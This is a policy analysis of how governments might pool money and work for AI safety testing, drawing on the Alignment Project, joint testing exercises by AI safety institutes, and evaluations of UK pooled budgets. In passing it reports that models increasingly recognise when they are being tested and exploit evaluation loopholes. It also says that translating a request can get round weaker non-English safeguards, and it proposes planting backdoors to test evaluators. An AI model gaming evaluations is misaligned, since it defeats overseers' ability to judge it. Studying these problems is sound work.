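The simplest way to pool money is for a government with a working programme to let others pay into it. Britain did this with the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025. The project funds alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It doesn't pay for testing, but it shows how several governments can support one AI safety programme.

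The fund started with a little over £15 million and grew to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Canada and Australia joined through their own AI safety institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists two British research funders, a Canadian research organization, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and a group of philanthropies and investors.

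More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The average would be £450,000 if all the money were awarded as grants, but partners can also contribute computing time or venture capital. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the offer included up to £5 million in cloud credits.

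This arrangement needs no treaty or new organization, and researchers fill in one application instead of several. But the partners depend on Britain to keep the programme going. When UK AISI announced the first grants, it said applications for the next round would open "this summer". According to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A partner government that had set money aside for a second round would have to find another use for it or return it.

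Two governments can also support the same organization without a common fund. Canada is investing C$150 million and Germany €100 million in LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build safer AI systems, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). That is several times the total for the Alignment Project, which also gave LawZero one of its 60 grants. Canada and Germany don't need to agree on how to choose among 800 applicants, but they are putting a lot of money behind one group's ideas.

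### Matched funding in the European Union

The European Union is the main exception to the lack of a common treasury, because its members already pay into a shared budget under agreed rules. Since 2023 it has used some of that budget for four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, which cover healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. A company that has built a weeding robot, for instance, can try it in a real field while specialists measure the results.

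The Union pays half the cost and national sources pay the other half. The four networks together have more than €220 million for five years, an average of about €11 million per network per year.

Matching makes the decision easier for a finance ministry, because a country that spends €5 million gets a facility worth €10 million. But under a strict matching rule, if the country withdraws its €5 million, the facility also loses the Union's €5 million. The rule also favours countries that can afford their half, which are often those that already have laboratories. A sliding rate would help poorer countries. The EU already pays up to 85 per cent of the cost of some projects in its poorer regions, and could do the same for testing.

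These facilities mostly help companies prepare products for sale. They aren't designed to find out whether an unreleased model could help somebody build a weapon.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a different kind of shared testing. Article 84 requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These would test products for the national authorities that check whether goods on sale obey the law, and give those authorities independent technical advice. A small country that suspected a medical AI system of being unsafe could ask one of these structures to examine it. The article doesn't set a budget.

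Under Article 69, national authorities can also call on a panel of independent scientists, and may have to pay a fee. This resembles the reimbursable agreements that American agencies use. For the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, the act gives the Commission the power to run evaluations on behalf of the whole Union. Other groups of countries would struggle to copy this, because they have no shared law that developers must obey.

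### Sharing the work without sharing the money

The international network of AI safety institutes avoids the treasury problem by having each member pay its own staff. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has run three joint testing exercises.

| Date | Who led | What members tested | What they learned |
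|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, accuracy when answering from a given text, and use of several languages | Joint testing is possible, but members must agree on methods first |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and Britain | Whether Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 followed safety rules in ten languages | Safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English, and people still had to check the AI graders |
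| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | Whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and how well they could hack | Tests of agents need common methods before countries can compare results |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the first exercise a proof of concept. The second produced the most useful findings, and for it members translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Few institutes could have done this alone, and each could contribute something the others lacked. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Kenya among the contributors, so a country doesn't need a large laboratory to do useful work.

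The third exercise focused more on methods than on the models' scores. The UK AI Security Institute lists nine participants, counting the European Commission as one. Only three of them ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). This is a sensible way to divide specialist work, but it means the network relies on a few well-funded members for its hardest tests and can't pay for a replacement if one of them is busy. The United States, which helped lead the first exercise, isn't listed as a participant in the second or third.

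Secrecy caused little trouble in the first two exercises because anyone could download the models. An unreleased model would be much harder to share because it could be stolen. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that two institutes with a close relationship can cooperate more closely than the whole network can.

The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits its signatories to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format and creating a public repository for them. The first list of signatories included the governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not on it.

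The passage on the repository doesn't specify a host or a budget. Money should be a small obstacle, since a similar public dashboard needed only a modest grant. The lack of staff to check that companies keep their promises is a more serious one. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raises this objection in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. The declaration is not binding, so a company could publish its flattering results and call the rest sensitive.

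The repository could also weaken the tests it is meant to share. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers may also train new models on questions that are freely available online, even by accident. It would be safer to publish the results, the software and a few sample questions, and share the remaining questions only with institutes that agree to protect them.

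### A trustee holds the money

If no country wants another to run the fund, they can give their contributions to a trustee. In a United Nations multi-partner trust fund, governments and other donors give money to an administrative agent, usually a UN office. A steering committee chooses the projects, the agent sends out the money, and UN agencies or other approved bodies do the work.

The agent normally keeps 1 per cent of each contribution, and UN agencies add 7 per cent to their direct costs for overhead. If donors give $100 million, the agent takes $1 million, leaving UN agencies about $92.5 million to spend on the work and $6.5 million for overhead. These fees are reasonable for governments that would otherwise have to negotiate separate contracts, though the fund's secretariat costs extra.

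Steering committees usually decide by consensus. This protects small donors from being outvoted but also lets any one member delay a decision. Consensus might work for a yearly budget, but it would be a poor way to decide which model to test next when a developer offers access for only 30 days.

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity obtain basic computing power, data, models and skills over two to four years. Donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts would review proposals. The fund could be temporary, with goals set in advance and a plan for closing once it met them. The proposal doesn't specify fees or a voting rule.

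Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money voluntarily. Large technology platforms could also donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. The UN compares this to the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But governments such as France made the ticket charge compulsory, so the comparison overstates how much voluntary donations are likely to raise.

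Another suggestion is to borrow against future donations. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds that the pledges will repay. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. An AI fund could build data centres early this way, but the method works poorly for test suites, because donors could still be paying for a suite a decade after newer models had made it obsolete.

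The fund remains a proposal. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for it, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. In July he was still preparing recommendations for the fund, though more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network, as The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports. In late November, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

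Even with the full $3 billion, the fund wouldn't create an international testing laboratory, because its main purpose is to help countries develop and use AI. It could still train people who later work in a national testing body.

### Canada's technology stability board

Canada wants a new body that would deal with safety directly. At a G7 meeting in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum where countries could agree on standards. An OpenAI executive quoted by Hemmadi (2026) said Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and recommends rules for it. By September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers. He said it would evaluate models before their release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety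 organization*).

No funding for the board has been announced so far. Canada's November budget says only that the government is exploring the idea, according to BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?*. The same budget gives C$6.2 million over four years for Canada's part in the Global Partnership on AI, a separate international group. On 3 December, Solomon called the board urgent but wouldn't confirm that it would be created. The C$2 million he announced that day was for cybersecurity research at Canada's own institute, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

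The Financial Stability Board is a model for only part of the plan. It leaves its members to inspect banks at home, and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, hosts the board and pays for its small staff. A similar body could agree on standards for AI tests cheaply if it found a host, but testing models before release would need a laboratory. If the seven G7 countries equally shared the $84 million that IFP budgets for an equipped centre, each would pay $12 million a year, which is more than Congress now gives the American centre.

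The board would also need access to American models, and President Trump opposes calls for more regulation. Companies could volunteer their models without the US government's support, but they might hesitate after the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* mentions a separate proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency to oversee advanced AI. That proposal would face the same difficulty.

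### Who gains and who pays

Taxpayers in a few countries pay for most public AI safety testing, while everyone can benefit from the findings. A country without a testing body avoids the cost of building one and may contribute nothing. British or American legislators could reasonably ask why they should pay for warnings that help governments that have chosen not to pay.

But dangers found abroad also threaten the countries that pay. The second joint exercise is good evidence of this. If a model's safeguards are weaker in Telugu than in English, a criminal in London can translate a request into Telugu. A tester who finds that weakness protects Britain as well as India, if the developer fixes it.

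Incident reports have a similar value, but many governments aren't set up to collect them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30 per cent of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The first sign of a flaw could therefore appear in a country that has nobody to pass it on.

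Suppose five rich countries split the cost of small reporting offices in 20 other countries, at $500,000 per office per year. Each would pay $2 million of the $10 million annual total. If a serious flaw in a widely used model would cost each of the five $200 million, the offices would be worth the money if they cut the yearly chance of that loss by at least one percentage point. These figures are invented, but the required reduction is small enough to make it plausible that the funding countries would benefit.

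The reply doesn't justify funding every activity in every country. Another biological testing laboratory would add little if an existing one already did the job well, and giving more countries copies of unreleased models could make theft easier. Countries without testers may not gain the most from a warning, because they may lack the staff to act on it. The money is probably best spent on testing models in different languages, reporting offices and help with repairs. Recipients can contribute translations and incident data, which are worth more to the pool than a token payment.

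### What can cross borders

Research grants work most easily across borders, because a mathematician in one country can do useful work with another's money. Test methods, translations and results for publicly available models are also easy to share, as are scientific reviews. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, while UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, supplied its secretariat. The writers had full control of the content, so the governments didn't have to agree on every sentence.

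Countries can share the lessons of an incident more easily than the money to respond to it. A reserve fund like the American one depends on a minister's declaration and a national budget, and few ministers would let a foreign committee spend that money during an emergency. Countries could agree in advance to lend each other specialists, with the receiving country paying their wages and travel costs.

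Classified tests and the power to restrict a model have mostly stayed with national governments, although the European Commission has powers over general-purpose models in the EU. Access to unreleased models is less strictly national, since American companies already give it to UK AISI. Other governments could rely on UK AISI's conclusions without holding the models. They would need a written promise that it will share urgent warnings, and they could offer specialists or money in return.

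## What evaluations of pooled public budgets have found

Governments have often pooled budgets for problems that no single department can handle, such as youth violence or the care of frail older people. Some of the most detailed evaluations come from Britain. They generally found that the organizations involved worked together more, but they rarely found savings, and the effects on the public were small or unclear. None of these pools funded tests of advanced AI models, so they offer only indirect evidence about AI evaluation.

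Better cooperation doesn't guarantee savings or better outcomes. Agencies that meet every week can still duplicate each other's work, and a pooled budget can save money by providing less.

### The Better Care Fund

England's Better Care Fund began in April 2015. In each area, the health service and the local authority, which pays for social care such as home helps and nursing homes, had to put money into a shared budget and agree on a plan for it. Areas across England had to pool at least £3.8 billion in total in the first year, and they pooled £5.3 billion.

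People who get good care at home should need hospital less, and local plans implied savings of £511 million. *Health and social care integration* (2017), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the British Parliament, compared the plans with the results.

| Measure, 2015–16 | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency hospital admissions | 106,000 fewer | 87,000 more |
| Days that patients spent waiting to leave hospital | 293,000 fewer | 185,000 more |
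| Older people moving permanently into care homes, per 100,000 | 659 | 628 |
| Older people still at home 91 days after leaving hospital with rehabilitation support | 81.9% | 82.7% |

The first two results cost £457 million more than planned. Nobody knows what the fund itself saved or cost, because the departments in charge didn't track savings locally and said they had no mandate to do so.

Participants were much more positive. About 91 per cent of areas said carrying out their plan had improved joint working, and 76 per cent said the pooled budget had led to more joined-up services. These answers are weak evidence because the areas were judging their own schemes. The extra £1.5 billion that areas pooled voluntarily is better evidence that they saw some value in pooling. But areas that already worked closely together told the auditors that the fund's paperwork had held them back.

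The missed targets don't show that pooling did harm, because hospital admissions might have risen faster without the fund. The number of older people was rising, and local authorities had cut their spending on adult social care by 10 per cent in real terms since 2009–10. Every area had to take part, so there was no area without the fund to use as a comparison.

The fund's design also made savings hard to achieve. The health service put money into the pool but still had to pay for every emergency admission, so it faced a shortfall if admissions didn't fall within the year. Even a fall would have saved little at first, because a hospital pays for a ward's staff and building until it can close the whole ward.

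The government tried to manage this risk by holding back £197 million, which areas could release as admissions fell. Areas released about £70 million, although their results justified only £56 million. The rules allowed local agreements, and only about half of the areas received the amount their results implied.

### Reviews of other health and care schemes

Other evaluations found results similar to the Better Care Fund's. The National Audit Office reported that the Nuffield Trust, a health research institute, had evaluated more than 30 forms of community-based care by 2013, with "almost overwhelmingly negative" results for reducing emergency admissions and their cost. A 2014 University of York review found that combining health and care funds seldom improved health, and found no evidence of a lasting fall in hospital use.

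*Integrating Funds for Health and Social Care*, the 2015 journal version of the York review by Anne Mason and colleagues, covered 38 schemes in eight countries. Of the 34 that measured hospital costs or use, only three had significantly lower use than ordinary care. More than half of the 24 that measured health found no significant effect. But many schemes improved access to care, and some revealed so much unmet need that their total costs rose.

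Results were more encouraging for the integrated health system in Canterbury, New Zealand, and the Medicare Shared Savings Program in the United States, which both saved money and improved outcomes by moving care out of hospitals. The National Audit Office accepts those results but notes that the two health systems differ greatly from England's and that both programmes relied on sustained investment and trust between organizations. English areas that achieved better-coordinated care had been working on it for up to 20 years.

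### The Shared Outcomes Fund

The British Treasury's Shared Outcomes Fund pays for pilot projects with new money rather than money from departments' existing budgets. The Treasury set aside £200 million in 2019 and added the same amount in each of the next two spending reviews. Each pilot has one lead department, supporting public bodies, and an evaluation plan. The fund had supported 44 projects by the end of May 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2023).

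New money helps because a department otherwise has little reason to pay for benefits that appear in another department's results, but it hasn't made joint budgeting normal. Civil Service World's *‘Disappointing’ lack of joint bids hindering cross government work, says HMT* reports that the Treasury has called the general lack of joint bids from departments "disappointing".

One of the pilots has an unusually strong evaluation. It placed teams of specialists, such as speech therapists, youth workers and mental health staff, in 22 schools for children who can't attend mainstream ones. The Department for Education led the work with five other departments and the Youth Justice Board. The fund provided £15.6 million for two years, or about £710,000 per school.

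In *Alternative Provision Specialist Taskforce*, Picken, Zhang and colleagues (2025) evaluated the pilot using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in all other schools of that kind from the change in the pilot schools over the same period. For example, if attendance rose by five percentage points in the pilot schools and by two in the others, the estimated effect would be three points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pilot, so the evaluators checked whether the two groups' earlier trends matched.

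On its two main outcomes, the pilot had no effect on whether younger pupils returned to mainstream school and a small positive effect on whether the oldest ones went on to further study. It also raised attendance, a secondary measure, by about seven days per pupil in the following year. The results for years one and two did not include any effect on violence, which the pilot aimed to reduce.

Staff thought the specialists were improving children's wellbeing, but too many questionnaires were missing for the evaluators to confirm this. The charity that paid for the evaluation recommends funding the teams for another five years, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Alternative Provision Specialist Taskforce*. It argues, reasonably, that a return to mainstream school isn't always best for the child. But the evaluators had chosen return to mainstream school as a main test, and the case for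 expansion now rests largely on the attendance figure.

A second programme, Partnerships for People and Place, gave 13 local authorities about £3 million in total. Each chose a local problem, such as fuel poverty or school absence, and tried to solve it with help from central government. Ipsos' *Partnerships for People and Place Programme* (2023) evaluated the programme, mainly through interviews, monthly check-ins and documents, without a comparison group.

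The programme introduced 119 teams in central government to the local projects, but only 47 of them dealt with the same project more than once. Members of the working group in central government attended an average of three of the 16 meetings. Seven of the 13 projects met their short-term goals, and all seven gave most of the credit to local partners.

Central officials clearly removed a policy obstacle in only one place, Bradford, where they helped the council change the terms of a housing grant so that outpatients under 55 could use empty homes. This freed hospital beds. Ipsos also examined whether eight of the projects could cover their costs. Three showed some progress, but Ipsos couldn't say whether they would break even because it had no count of the people they had helped.

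### The security funds

Britain's pooled security funds are closer to AI evaluation because they involve secret work and are meant to prevent harm. The Conflict, Stability and Security Fund began in 2015 with more than £1 billion a year for several departments' work in unstable countries. In 2017, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that the government had withheld too much information for the committee to hold the government to account for the spending. In 2018, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the British aid watchdog, rated the fund's aid programmes amber-red, its second-lowest score. It found that the fund had helped departments act together and respond flexibly, but that many programmes measured their results poorly.

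The Integrated Security Fund replaced it in 2024 and also took in the National Cyber Programme. The UK government's *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025) says the fund gives departments flexible money beyond their core budgets and encourages an integrated approach. This describes the fund's purpose, and the government is reporting on its own fund, so the report can't show whether the change worked.

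Nobody could say how much safer the earlier cyber programme had made the country, because officials weren't measuring many of its performance indicators. The programme received £1.3 billion of a £1.9 billion national strategy for 2016 to 2021, according to Enterprise Times' *NAO calls UK government cyber security programme farce* (2019). The National Audit Office found that officials weren't measuring 107 of the indicators, a third of the total, because they either had little confidence in the evidence or planned to start measuring later, Tech Monitor reports.

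### GAO's eight practices

In the United States, GAO has a widely used checklist for agencies that work together. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) lists eight practices:

- Agree on the outcomes.
- Track progress and hold people accountable for it.
- Build trust and a common vocabulary.
- Name a leader and plan for that person's departure.
- Settle who does what and how the group decides.
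- Include everyone with a stake in the work.
- Share staff, money and information.
- Put the agreement in writing and keep it up to date.

All of this is sensible, but the evidence comes mostly from experience and opinion. GAO's *Results-Oriented Government* (2005) set out an early version of the list and illustrated it with three collaborations. GAO revised the list in 2012 after reviewing more than 300 of its own reports and interviewing experts. A 2014 study followed four interagency groups, but GAO had sought out groups that worked well, as Government Executive's *Busting the Barriers to Interagency Collaboration* (2014) points out. The study therefore can't show whether unsuccessful groups did the same things.

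For the 2023 edition, GAO "validated" the practices by reviewing research, interviewing nine specialists and six award-winning senior officials, and drawing examples from 58 of its reports. These steps did not include comparing agencies that followed the practices with similar agencies that didn't. GAO used a survey of about 4,000 federal managers to test for statistical links, but the survey covered practices that encourage the use of evidence, not these eight.

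GAO has nonetheless asked Congress to require interagency groups in high-risk areas to write collaboration plans based on the practices, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025). Writing a plan takes little work, so the requirement is probably worthwhile even on weak evidence. Having some groups start a year before others would be better, because GAO could then compare them.

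### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of pooling

The table separates the three results for the main cases. The last column matters most for deciding how much to trust the others.

| Case | More joint work? | Money saved? | Better outcomes? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better Care Fund, first year | Yes, according to participants | Planned savings missed | Two targets met, two missed | Its plans and the previous year |
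| School specialist teams | Yes, according to staff | No saving shown | Better attendance, little effect on the main outcomes | Other schools of the same kind |
| Partnerships for People and Place | Some, often brief | Unclear | Seven of 13 projects met short-term goals | No comparison group |
| Conflict, Stability and Security Fund | Yes, according to the aid watchdog | Unknown | Poorly measured | No comparison group |
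| York review of 38 schemes | Often difficult | Rarely | Usually no clear effect on health | Ordinary care, in some studies |

Even the school study, which had a good comparison group, compared schools that had extra specialists with schools that didn't. It can't show whether the same specialists would have done as well if the Department for Education had paid for them alone. Mason and colleagues found that every comparative study they reviewed tested pooled money together with the new services it bought. To test pooling itself, a government would have to give some areas a shared budget and others the same amount in separate budgets.

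Partners also volunteer, or officials choose them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of pooling from strengths they already had. The Partnerships programme chose its 13 local authorities from a list of 33 and gave the most money to those with the strongest plans. If they had done well, their skill might have been the reason. Areas that pooled more than the minimum in the Better Care Fund probably had better relations between partners to begin with.

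The Blavatnik School of Government reports that more than 90 per cent of the 54,213 people in projects backed by Britain's Life Chances Fund, which helped pay for local services, achieved at least one intended outcome. Without a comparison, this rate is weak evidence that the projects worked, because a single outcome is an easy standard to meet and some people would have met it anyway.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

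The most consistent finding is that partners need a reason to pay. England's Better Care Fund was meant to reduce hospital admissions, but hospitals earned money from treating more patients. Without a reason to pay, partners may not take part even when central government orders them to. In July 2026, members of Parliament reported that the Treasury and the Department for Education had not committed to a shared system for back-office services, although the Cabinet Office said participation was mandatory. According to Computer Weekly, the Treasury claimed the right to decide for itself.

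Short timescales can also limit what pooled budgets achieve. According to the Youth Endowment Fund (2024), the Department for Education extended the school pilot by 18 months, partly to give the evaluators two full years of delivery to study and partly to keep specialists from leaving. Ipsos found that one year was too short for the Partnerships projects to change central government's rules. Staff turnover made this worse because each new official had to rebuild the relationship.

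Partners also need compatible data and systems. UKAuthority's *NAO highlights data sharing problems in government* reports that in a Treasury and Cabinet Office survey of 229 practitioners, 63 per cent said technical problems made it hard to share data, and 62 per cent blamed departments' unwillingness. The sample wasn't representative, but the Cabinet Office had a similar problem with a single recruitment platform for the civil service. It signed a £22 million contract for the platform in 2024, then gave up on the central version, largely because it didn't work well with departments' other systems. The change of plan will cost between £26 million and £38 million, according to Civil Service World's *Government's shared services strategy 'unlikely to reach full potential'*.

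Evaluations differ on the value of starting small. GAO recommends early successes because they build trust and momentum. But the National Audit Office found that some local health schemes that showed early promise did not sustain it or might not work on a larger scale. Both can be right if a small success improves morale but is a poor guide to what a large programme will achieve.

The evaluations also differ on how firmly to fix the goals. Most leaders of the Partnerships projects liked being free to change course without set targets. But the project teams struggled to tell central officials what they wanted, which was the main reason contact with those officials ended. GAO and the National Audit Office both want partners to define common goals early. A good compromise is to fix the result the partners want and leave the method open.

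### What carries over to AI evaluation

Pooling would probably save more in AI testing than its poor record on savings suggests. The Better Care Fund tried to cut spending on existing hospitals, whereas many agencies have not yet built an AI laboratory and can save by never building one. But auditors can't easily check avoided costs, as GAO's dispute over the Technology Modernization Fund's savings showed. Each contributor should therefore write down, before it joins, what it would have built and at what cost.

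The lesson about unfunded duties applies almost directly to AI testing. If Congress moved money from CISA into a pool for AI testing, CISA would still have to respond to attacks on government computers. Better tests might eventually reduce that work, but not within the same budget year. Just as some health schemes uncovered unmet need, a good testing centre may also find more dangers than agencies have the staff to fix, which would raise total spending.

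AI testing is harder to pool than most services because specialists are scarce and a shared budget doesn't create more of them. If the Energy Department lends a weapons expert to the testing centre, evaluators of the centre will count the expert's work there as a benefit, but they also need to measure the work left undone at the department, which they might otherwise miss.

AI changes too quickly for the usual kind of evaluation. The main school results covered a period that ended in August 2023 but appeared in July 2025, and leading AI models would have changed several times in between. But a centre that tests ten models a year has ten chances to see whether it is improving, compared with the Better Care Fund's one set of yearly results. For each test, the centre can record how long it took, whether another agency repeated it, and whether anyone changed a decision because of the result.

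The hardest problem is that a pool may succeed by preventing incidents, which nobody can observe. Suppose, for illustration, that a country would have one serious AI incident every two years on average, and that a pool would halve the rate. If incidents arrive independently, the chance of five years without one is about 8 per cent without the pool and 29 per cent with it. Five years without an incident would be only modest evidence that the pool worked. Even with the pool, there would be a 13 per cent chance of three or more incidents in that time, which would make an effective pool look like a failure.

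Evaluators can get an answer sooner by planting faults, either known dangerous abilities or backdoors, in copies of a model and counting how many the testers find. If separate agency teams found 60 per cent of the faults and the pooled team found 80 per cent, evaluators would need about 80 planted faults for each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible if each copy contains several. But testers may be good at finding the kinds of fault that evaluators think to plant and still miss the ones nobody expected.

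If eight agencies want to join and the centre can take only four in the first year, it could also choose the four by lot and use the others as a comparison group. Eight is a small sample, and the waiting agencies would share much of the benefit because the centre would have to warn them about any dangerous model it found. The comparison would work better for services that only members receive, such as tests of their own AI systems or help during an incident.

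None of this needs to be expensive. The school evaluation cost £522,000, about 3 per cent of the pilot's grant. The same share of the $84 million that IFP budgets for an equipped American centre would be about $2.8 million a year.
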